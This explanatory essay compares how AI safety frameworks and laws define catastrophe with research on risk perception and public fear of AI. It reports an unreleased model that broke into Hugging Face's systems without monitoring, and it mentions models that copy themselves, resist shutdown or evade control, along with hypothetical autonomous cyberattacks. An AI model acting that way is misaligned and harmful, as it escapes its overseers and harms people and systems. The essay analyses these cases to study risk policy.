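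They proposed a framework to explain how an accident with so little direct harm can have such large effects. News of the accident passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of whom can strengthen or weaken the message. Constant coverage, public disputes between experts and dramatic headlines tend to strengthen it. People and institutions then respond, for example by avoiding a product or demanding new laws, and their responses also affect people who had nothing to do with the accident.

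In one example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but they lost sales too when worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%.

The same process can make people too relaxed. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that received little public attention.

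One explanation for the alarm over Three Mile Island is signal value, which is what people infer from an accident about the danger of similar events to come. A train wreck can kill many people without much wider disturbance, because people already know how trains crash. But a small reactor accident can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

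Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that the public then distorts, which makes it hard for them to say when a reaction is too strong. They also criticize conventional risk analysis for leaving out the wider costs of accidents. A power company should count those costs when deciding how much to spend on safety, but the costs of public alarm aren't evidence that the alarm was justified.

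### How much one accident should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability when new evidence arrives, provides a way to check whether a reaction is reasonable. Suppose engineers are unsure how often a country's reactors will have a serious accident. They can describe their uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has two settings. The shape works like the number of accidents they have already seen, and the rate works like the number of years they have been watching. Dividing the shape by the rate gives the estimated number of accidents per year. After n accidents in another t years,

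new estimate = (shape + n) ÷ (rate + t)

If the shape is 0.1 and the rate is 100 years, the engineers start by expecting one accident every 1,000 years. If one accident happens in the first ten years, the new estimate is 1.1 ÷ 110 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one every 100 years. The expected frequency has risen tenfold, even if the accident killed nobody. If each accident costs $10 billion, the expected loss has risen from $10 million to $100 million a year, which could justify much more spending on safety.

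One more car crash has no such effect. If a country had 360,000 fatal crashes in the past ten years, an extra one would raise the estimated annual number from 36,000 to 36,000.1.

The difference comes from how much people knew beforehand. In each row of the table, the engineers expect one accident every 1,000 years and then see one within ten years.

| Shape | Rate | New estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
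| 0.1 | 100 years | One every 100 years | 10 times |
| 1 | 1,000 years | One every 505 years | 2 times |
| 10 | 10,000 years | One every 910 years | 1.1 times |

People who disagree about how strongly to react to an accident may therefore disagree about how well anyone understood the technology. The table also suggests a good reason for some of the concern about hazards that score high on the unknown factor, which is that an accident with a new and poorly understood technology reveals more than an accident with a familiar one.

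An accident can also bring good news, as when the building at Three Mile Island contained the radiation. Suppose engineers had thought that 20% of such accidents would release a dangerous amount, and lowered their estimate to 17% after seeing one contained. The expected frequency of dangerous releases would still rise about eightfold, from one every 5,000 years to one every 600, so someone who ignored the containment would overreact only slightly.

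More serious overreactions happen when people count the same evidence repeatedly. A hundred news reports about one accident are evidence of only one accident. People may also apply the lesson of an accident too widely. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed problems with instruments and training that other plants could easily share, so stricter rules for all of them made sense. The Fukushima reactors failed after a tsunami, so their failure was much weaker evidence about inland reactors in southern Germany, though it was some evidence that regulators in a rich country could overlook a serious danger.

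Even a justified alarm can lead to a harmful response. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe shutdown and restart as by far the riskiest stages of operation.

People can also stop worrying too soon. In the first row of the table, another 40 years without an accident would lower the estimate only to 1.1 ÷ 150, or about one accident every 136 years. That rate is still more than seven times the estimate before the accident, but by then many people living near the reactors would be too young to remember it.

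## What AI safety frameworks and laws count as a catastrophe

AI developers and governments have written definitions of a catastrophe that determine which dangers a company must test for, guard against or report. The definitions differ in how many deaths they require, whether the deaths must occur in a single incident, and which causes count. Unlike the FN limits on industrial accidents, they don't set a maximum acceptable probability for a disaster.

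### OpenAI's five tests

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI watches a few abilities of its models especially closely and calls them Tracked Categories. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates passes five tests:

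- *Plausible.* There is an identifiable chain of causes leading from frontier AI to severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* At least one plausible scenario would cause harm of the size given above.
- *Net new.* Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with tools like those available in 2021.
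- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

An old kind of crime can still count as net new, because OpenAI compares the scale, the cost and the attacker as well as the type of harm. Criminals could already defraud pensioners by phone in 2021, but if a frontier model let one person defraud a million of them for $1,000, that fraud would count as net new.

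The fifth test contains an "or", so a slow harm can pass, but only if nobody can undo it. For example, losses of a little each month from a model's bad financial advice would fail the test if regulators could notice them and make the company fix the model and repay the savers.

None of the tests sets a minimum probability. A chain of causes with a one in ten chance and another with a one in ten million chance could both count as plausible. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether severe harm could occur with its safeguards in place.

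Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards before release. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development as well. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to create known threats. Both thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a model can cross one before it has harmed anybody.

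OpenAI also lists Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all five tests. They include nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in 2025.

### Which version is in force

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two events that led OpenAI to start rewriting the framework in August 2026. An upcoming model called Astra seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the second model because it underestimated what the model could do. The breach fell far short of the framework's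 definition of severe harm and, like the accident at Three Mile Island, mattered mainly as a warning.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger monitoring, tighter security and more work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). The company announced no change to how much harm counts as severe.

The 2025 version still appears to be in force. In September, OpenAI used that version's wording to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, then concluded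 that its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for documenting safety before it continues large training runs. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assessed two new models, Astra and Sol, in the same three Tracked Categories. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and it also rated Astra High for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

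### California's law and OpenAI's second definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident is only part of the law's definition. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute to the incident by doing at least one of three things:

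- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

An incident therefore has to be both large enough and of the right kind.

If "thousands" of people means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for people and 200 times California's for money. The two also count different losses. If a cyberattack closed a country's ports for a month and cost businesses $300 billion in lost trade without damaging anything, that would be economic damage under OpenAI's definition, but a court might not accept it as damage to property under California's law.

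OpenAI also uses California's figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which it relies on to comply with SB 53. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This wording leaves out serious injuries, but OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that the term covers everything that counts as catastrophic under the California law. An incident of this size is only one example of a systemic risk, so the definition doesn't strictly exclude smaller or more scattered harms.

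When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two definitions at once. An attack that killed 100 people could be catastrophic under California law and still fall far short of severe harm under the framework.

California is still working out how to apply SB 53, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect how other governments regulate AI.

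### New York and the European Union

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. It did not have to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

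The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and one feature that can make a risk systemic under the code is that its effects are hard to reverse.

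| Text | People harmed | Money | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes, for these figures |
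| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | No figure | No figure | No |

Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the four European risks to fit into this kind of table. OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behavior, for example by using a model to interfere in an election. The company has defined three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, so it lists the risk without a threshold. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

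### Other developers

Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, so that severe harm could reasonably be expected. The framework doesn't specify a number of deaths. Its other thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

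When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI later chose the same figures. In 2025, Anthropic's formal thresholds covered help with weapons and the automation of AI research.

Meta's 2025 framework used four tests: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that these influenced its own tests, and it added a requirement that the risk be measurable. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, but its list of cybersecurity outcomes included widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Each victim may lose just a few thousand dollars, so this damage could be catastrophic only in total.

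### Three invented cases

The effect of all this wording is easier to see with examples.

- *The gas attack.* A man with some training in chemistry gets expert-level help from a frontier model, which he could not have found elsewhere. He makes a nerve agent and kills 60 people in a train station.
- *The wrong doses.* A frontier model that answers medical questions sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Over a year, 600 people die, one at a time, in different towns.
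- *The lost elections.* For ten years, political campaigns use frontier models to send voters false stories written for each of them. Nobody dies, but by the end few people believe any election result, and nothing can restore their trust.

| Text | Gas attack | Wrong doses | Lost elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too few deaths, but the model's ability would count | Too few deaths | No deaths or measured economic damage |
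| California's SB 53 | Counts | Separate incidents of the wrong kind | No single incident, and the wrong kind of harm |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Counts as harmful manipulation, with no threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Too few deaths | Probably the wrong kind of harm | No deaths, and the wrong kind of harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Counts | Might count | Counts as harmful manipulation |

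#### Sixty deaths in one attack

The gas attack meets California's definition because it kills more than 50 people in one incident and involves expert-level help with a chemical weapon. If the man had instead used the model to plan an arson attack that killed the same 60 people, the attack would not count, because the model would not have helped with a listed weapon, acted on its own or evaded anyone's control. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

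An attack that killed sixty people would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But a model that can help someone with basic training make a known chemical weapon would still reach the framework's High threshold, so OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it. Those safeguards could prevent an attack of that size.

#### Six hundred deaths in separate incidents

The wrong doses kill ten times as many people as the gas attack, but each incident kills only one person, so California's law excludes them. The law would still exclude them if one faulty update caused all 600 deaths in a single night. A lawyer could reasonably call that a single incident, but bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists.

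Changing the cause of the deaths instead of their timing isolates the effect of the single-incident rule. Imagine that a model acting on its own carried out 12 cyberattacks on hospitals, each of which killed exactly 50 people and injured nobody else, for a total of 600 deaths again. Each attack would be the kind of harm the law covers, but none would be large enough, because the law requires more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The law would probably still apply to this model because it covers foreseeable risks as well as past harm, and after a few attacks that killed 50 people, one that killed 51 would be easy to foresee.

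OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident, so the wrong doses fail its size test only because 600 deaths is fewer than "thousands". If they killed 6,000 people, they would pass, and the result would depend on the other tests. One is whether bad medical advice could have killed that many people in 2021 without frontier AI. The fifth test is harder to apply because its wording doesn't make clear whether it covers each death or the whole series. Each death is immediate and permanent, but the company could prevent further deaths by correcting the model.

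There would have been enough deaths to meet New York's original definition, and the gaps between them would not have mattered. The case would probably still have fallen outside the definition because no weapon was involved, unless a court decided that a person who gave the same advice would have been guilty of a crime such as reckless killing.

Under the European rules, 600 deaths could count as a risk to public health. But a systemic risk has to arise from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, so deaths caused by a model that isn't good enough to get doses right might not qualify.

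#### A slow harm that nobody can undo

The lost elections meet none of the criteria in California's definition, since they involve no single incident, no death or injury, and no property damage. The European code and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework both explicitly cover them as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for when this risk makes a model too dangerous.

The Preparedness Framework would exclude this case because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm. Slowness alone would not exclude it, because the harm is irremediable. If the loss of trust also cost the economy $300 billion, the harm would count as severe. The case would still have to be measurable, and it could fail that test, given OpenAI's view that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing a model beforehand.

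The case would also fail OpenAI's fifth test if people could restore trust in elections within a few years, however much harm the loss of trust had done in the meantime.

### When small harms can count

Some parts of these texts allow for harm that accumulates over many incidents. OpenAI sets its High threshold for cybersecurity partly because a model could automate and increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks". If criminals used such a model to lock companies' files and demand payment in 20,000 ransomware attacks, and each attack cost $10 million, the total of $200 billion would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. Each attack would cause only a hundredth of the $1 billion loss that California requires for a single incident.

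OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry also refers to frequency. At that level, the company is concerned that attacks with known weapons would become more likely and more common. At the Critical level, it is concerned about new biological agents that could kill millions.

Other rules may still cover harms below these thresholds. In the footnote that defines severe harm, OpenAI says its wider set of safeguards deals with many less severe risks. The footnote gives no thresholds for these safeguards, so an outsider can't use it to judge how much protection they provide.

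SB 53 also has a lower threshold for reporting accidents than for planning against them. A developer must tell the state about any loss of control over a frontier model that causes a death or bodily injury, normally within 15 days. The wrong doses would still not have to be reported, because a model that answers a user's question with bad advice is still under control.

Other laws deal with some of the harms that SB 53 leaves out. In 2025, California also passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, where a single decision may harm only one person.

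## What the public and experts fear about AI

It isn't clear from a safety framework's wording why its writers focused on catastrophes. They may have shared, or responded to, the kind of dread people feel about nuclear power. If so, people should rate AI high on both the dread factor and the unknown factor, and they should worry more about catastrophes than about everyday harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Warnings about catastrophe should also make them care less about those harms.

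### Ratings of AI on dread and the unknown

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards: generative AI, malware, phishing, identity theft, the theft of passwords and bank details, sharing information on social media, and browsing the web. Participants scored each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine qualities much like those in the 1978 study.

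Generative AI was the only hazard that scored high on both factors, but participants rated it and web browsing the least risky of the seven. For every hazard, people who felt more dread also tended to see more risk, but scores on the unknown factor were only weakly related to perceived risk. AI differed from the other hazards mainly because it was unfamiliar, which may be why its unusual position on the map didn't make it seem more dangerous.

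The questionnaire described generative AI as technology that produces text, images and videos, and gave ChatGPT as an example. A worker who pictures a chatbot drafting emails has little reason to think it riskier than having her bank password stolen. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people see AI systems that might escape human control.

### Extinction compared with surveillance and crime

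In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) showed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely the development was, how much personal risk it carried, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall.

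The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood of 0 is midway between "will not happen" and "will happen".

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood (public) | Likelihood (experts) | Risk (public) | Risk (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
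| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 |

The public saw more risk in criminal misuse and surveillance than in extinction. They rated 27 of the other 70 statements as riskier than extinction, which is the opposite of what the dread explanation predicts.

The result doesn't look like probability neglect either. Extinction would kill every respondent, so anyone who judged only how bad it would be should have given it the highest possible risk rating. Many people seem to have rated it lower because they thought it unlikely.

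The ratings are hard to take literally, though. On the scale from bad to good, the public rated extinction at −43 and misuse by criminals at −66, and few people can really think that crime is worse than the end of humanity. The typical respondent finished the whole survey in about ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues accept that the survey mostly captured emotional reactions to brief statements, not careful judgments.

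### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Other critics have also argued that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people:

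- Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May 2024, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June 2024, had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate dangers, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

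Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes across the studies, including support for a petition on responsible AI, but their main test of distraction used three ratings. "Capability" was whether AI would or could cause a harm, "likelihood" was the chance it would do so within ten years, and "impact" was how significant the harm would be if it happened. Study 1 used only capability. The researchers then realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about them separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

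The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
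| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

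Of the seven results for immediate risks, only the fall in perceived impact in Study 2 supports the critics. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear in Study 3. Study 3 is the better test because it was larger and its participants rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but that the two would have about the same impact if they happened. Rating biased decisions as about as significant as a catastrophe for humanity is strange, but it fits the evidence that people barely distinguish between very large harms.

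The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people dismiss other dangers. They can't rule out a small effect, or one that builds over years of news coverage. The headlines raised concern about existential risks by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so there was little new worry that could have reduced concern about anything else. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes draws the suitably cautious conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

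### What surveys can't show about budgets and laws

A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a government agency with limited staff may have to take people off one problem to work on another. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors who check hiring software for discrimination, and the government tells it to start testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. If the agency moves eight inspectors to the new work, only 12 will still be checking for discrimination. If it hires eight new people instead, all 20 can continue. Citizens might be equally worried about discrimination in both cases, so a survey of their worries would not show the difference.

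*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

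*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways that talk of extinction might distract institutions. Such talk might increase hype and investment in AI, but the paper suggests that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and that the investment then led to more concern about extinction. Talk of extinction might also give technology executives more influence. The paper agrees that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

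To answer the question about institutions, researchers would need records of spending, staff and legislation, and an estimate of what governments would have done without the warnings. California passed its companion chatbot law in the same year as SB 53, so attention to catastrophes did not stop its legislature from acting on harm to individuals. But one state's laws can't show whether its legislature would have done more without the warnings.

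### Which warnings make people want to act

Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win support for regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

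Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

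This method ranks messages without measuring how well any of them works. The ranking could be the same whether the best and worst messages would persuade 40% and 35% of people to sign a petition, or 4% and 1%. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have an interest in finding messages that succeed. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, which makes the poor result for their own cause more credible.

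They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience they can relate to an AI takeover. They also point to the availability heuristic. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

The best-known harms from nuclear power are disasters, while the memorable stories of harm from AI have mostly involved a single victim. The availability heuristic could therefore lead people to overestimate some everyday harms from AI and neglect a catastrophe that has never happened.

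### How opinion changed in 2026

Americans' concern about AI grew during 2026, so the earlier studies may understate how many people now fear a catastrophe. Much of the change began with ordinary worries. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who had become more skeptical about its effect on jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported a similar trend in a June survey.

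In a March YouGov poll about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy.

Fear of an AI catastrophe was widespread by September, after prominent warnings from people in the AI industry. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

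The polls asked different questions from the one in March, so these figures don't measure how much the warnings changed people's minds. People can also say they are "somewhat concerned" without much conviction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

The same poll is a rough check on whether the warnings distracted people from everyday harms. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If fear of extinction had replaced everyday worries, that share should have fallen. This is weak evidence, because the question was about harm on balance rather than people's priorities, but it is consistent with the experiments.

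Concern about AI also varies with politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. AI's novelty and potential for disaster are the same for both groups, so they can't explain the difference. The difference fits better with Kahan and colleagues' view that people's political outlook affects which dangers they fear.

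Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age, but the unknown factor, the tendency to fear unfamiliar risks more, would suggest the opposite pattern.

### Do experts fear AI more than the public does?

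Experts were much less worried about nuclear power than the public was, but some of those who know AI best have raised the alarm about it. In 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Hoes and Gilardi also cite an older survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

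But the German comparison looks more like the one for nuclear power. The public thought extinction and loss of control were considerably more likely than the academic experts did. The experts were more concerned about discrimination, giving "prefers certain groups of people" a likelihood of 67, compared with the public's 13. Experts in the 1970s similarly worried more than the public about X-rays, a familiar, undramatic risk. The 119 academics were volunteers, mostly from Germany, so they may not represent AI researchers elsewhere.

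Experts also disagree with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
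| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

An even split would have given each risk 12.5% of the experts' choices, and the most popular risk received only about twice that. The list mixes sudden disasters with harms that could build up slowly. The five-year limit also makes the results a poor guide to the experts' views on extinction, which many people expect later, if at all.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, includes comments on what people misunderstand about catastrophic risk. One expert thought the biggest danger was that people would dismiss catastrophe as impossible. Another thought people wrongly expect it to come from rogue AI rather than from damage to society that accumulates slowly. These individual comments don't show how common either view is, but the second shows that an expert can fear a catastrophe without expecting it to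 be sudden.

Whether experts are more worried than the public about AI depends on the group of experts and the harm in question, so AI does not simply reverse the pattern for nuclear power.

Comparing the public's fears with experts' is also a weaker way to detect bias about AI than about nuclear power. Researchers could check fears about reactors against engineering studies and past accidents, but they have no such standard for the chance that AI will destroy humanity. If the public's estimate is higher than the experts', either group could be wrong. Experts who chose to work on AI safety because they were already worried may overestimate the danger, and those whose careers depend on AI may underestimate it.

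Public dread probably does not explain the catastrophe thresholds. Companies began publishing their frameworks in 2023, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. In the 2024 experiments, people thought everyday harms were more likely than catastrophes, and American concern about extinction did not surge until September 2026. If a bias produced the thresholds, it was probably that of the specialists, executives and legislators who wrote them. None of these studies tested whether those people neglect probability.

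## The arguments over whether AI's catastrophe focus is a bias

Without tests of the people who wrote the catastrophe thresholds, anyone who accuses them of bias has to argue from the rules themselves. The charge has three premises:

1. AI safety frameworks and laws select harms by features that produce dread, such as many deaths at once and a loss of control.
2. Those features do not track expected harm.
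3. Developers and governments put their effort into the harms that the frameworks and laws select.

If all three are true, developers and governments undercount chronic harm from AI.

### The charge of bias

The rules resemble the dread factor. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths, and California's law covers models that evade human control. But someone who felt no dread and only wanted to prevent the largest losses would write much the same rules, since the dread factor seems to mostly measure severity. If dread had guided OpenAI, its list would probably look different. Nuclear disaster is the classic dreaded hazard, and a model that copies itself and resists shutdown sounds extremely hard to control. Yet OpenAI fully tracks cyberattacks and treats both of these as Research Categories, which don't meet all its tests for full tracking.

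Even if dread led people to these rules, that would only explain why they believe AI could cause a catastrophe, not show that they are wrong. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but there may still be one, so somebody should look. Evidence of dread would likewise be a reason to check the thresholds against other evidence. People who dismiss the danger because they can't recall an AI catastrophe may also be right, even if the unavailability heuristic explains their confidence.

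The premise about expected harm is stronger, since none of these rules sets a minimum probability. A one in a billion chance of a million deaths comes to only 0.001 expected deaths, far fewer than from a fault that is certain to kill 600. Expected harm also depends on the size of the event, though. Nobody knows whether losses from AI have a heavy tail, but if they do, the largest events could account for much of the total.

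Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related charge in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future). They found many bold claims with little support, such as a prediction that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. They also cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" reasoning, which is very close to probability neglect. A writer starts with "if AI learned to improve itself, it might escape our control", and a few pages later discusses what to do about the escape as though someone had shown that it would happen.

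The review is weaker evidence about the frameworks. Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and other work that wasn't peer reviewed, although they accept that such work dominates the debate. Finding poor arguments in academic papers also doesn't show that OpenAI relied on those arguments. The company based Astra's Critical rating on the model's working cyberattacks, so the rating didn't depend on any theory about machine consciousness.

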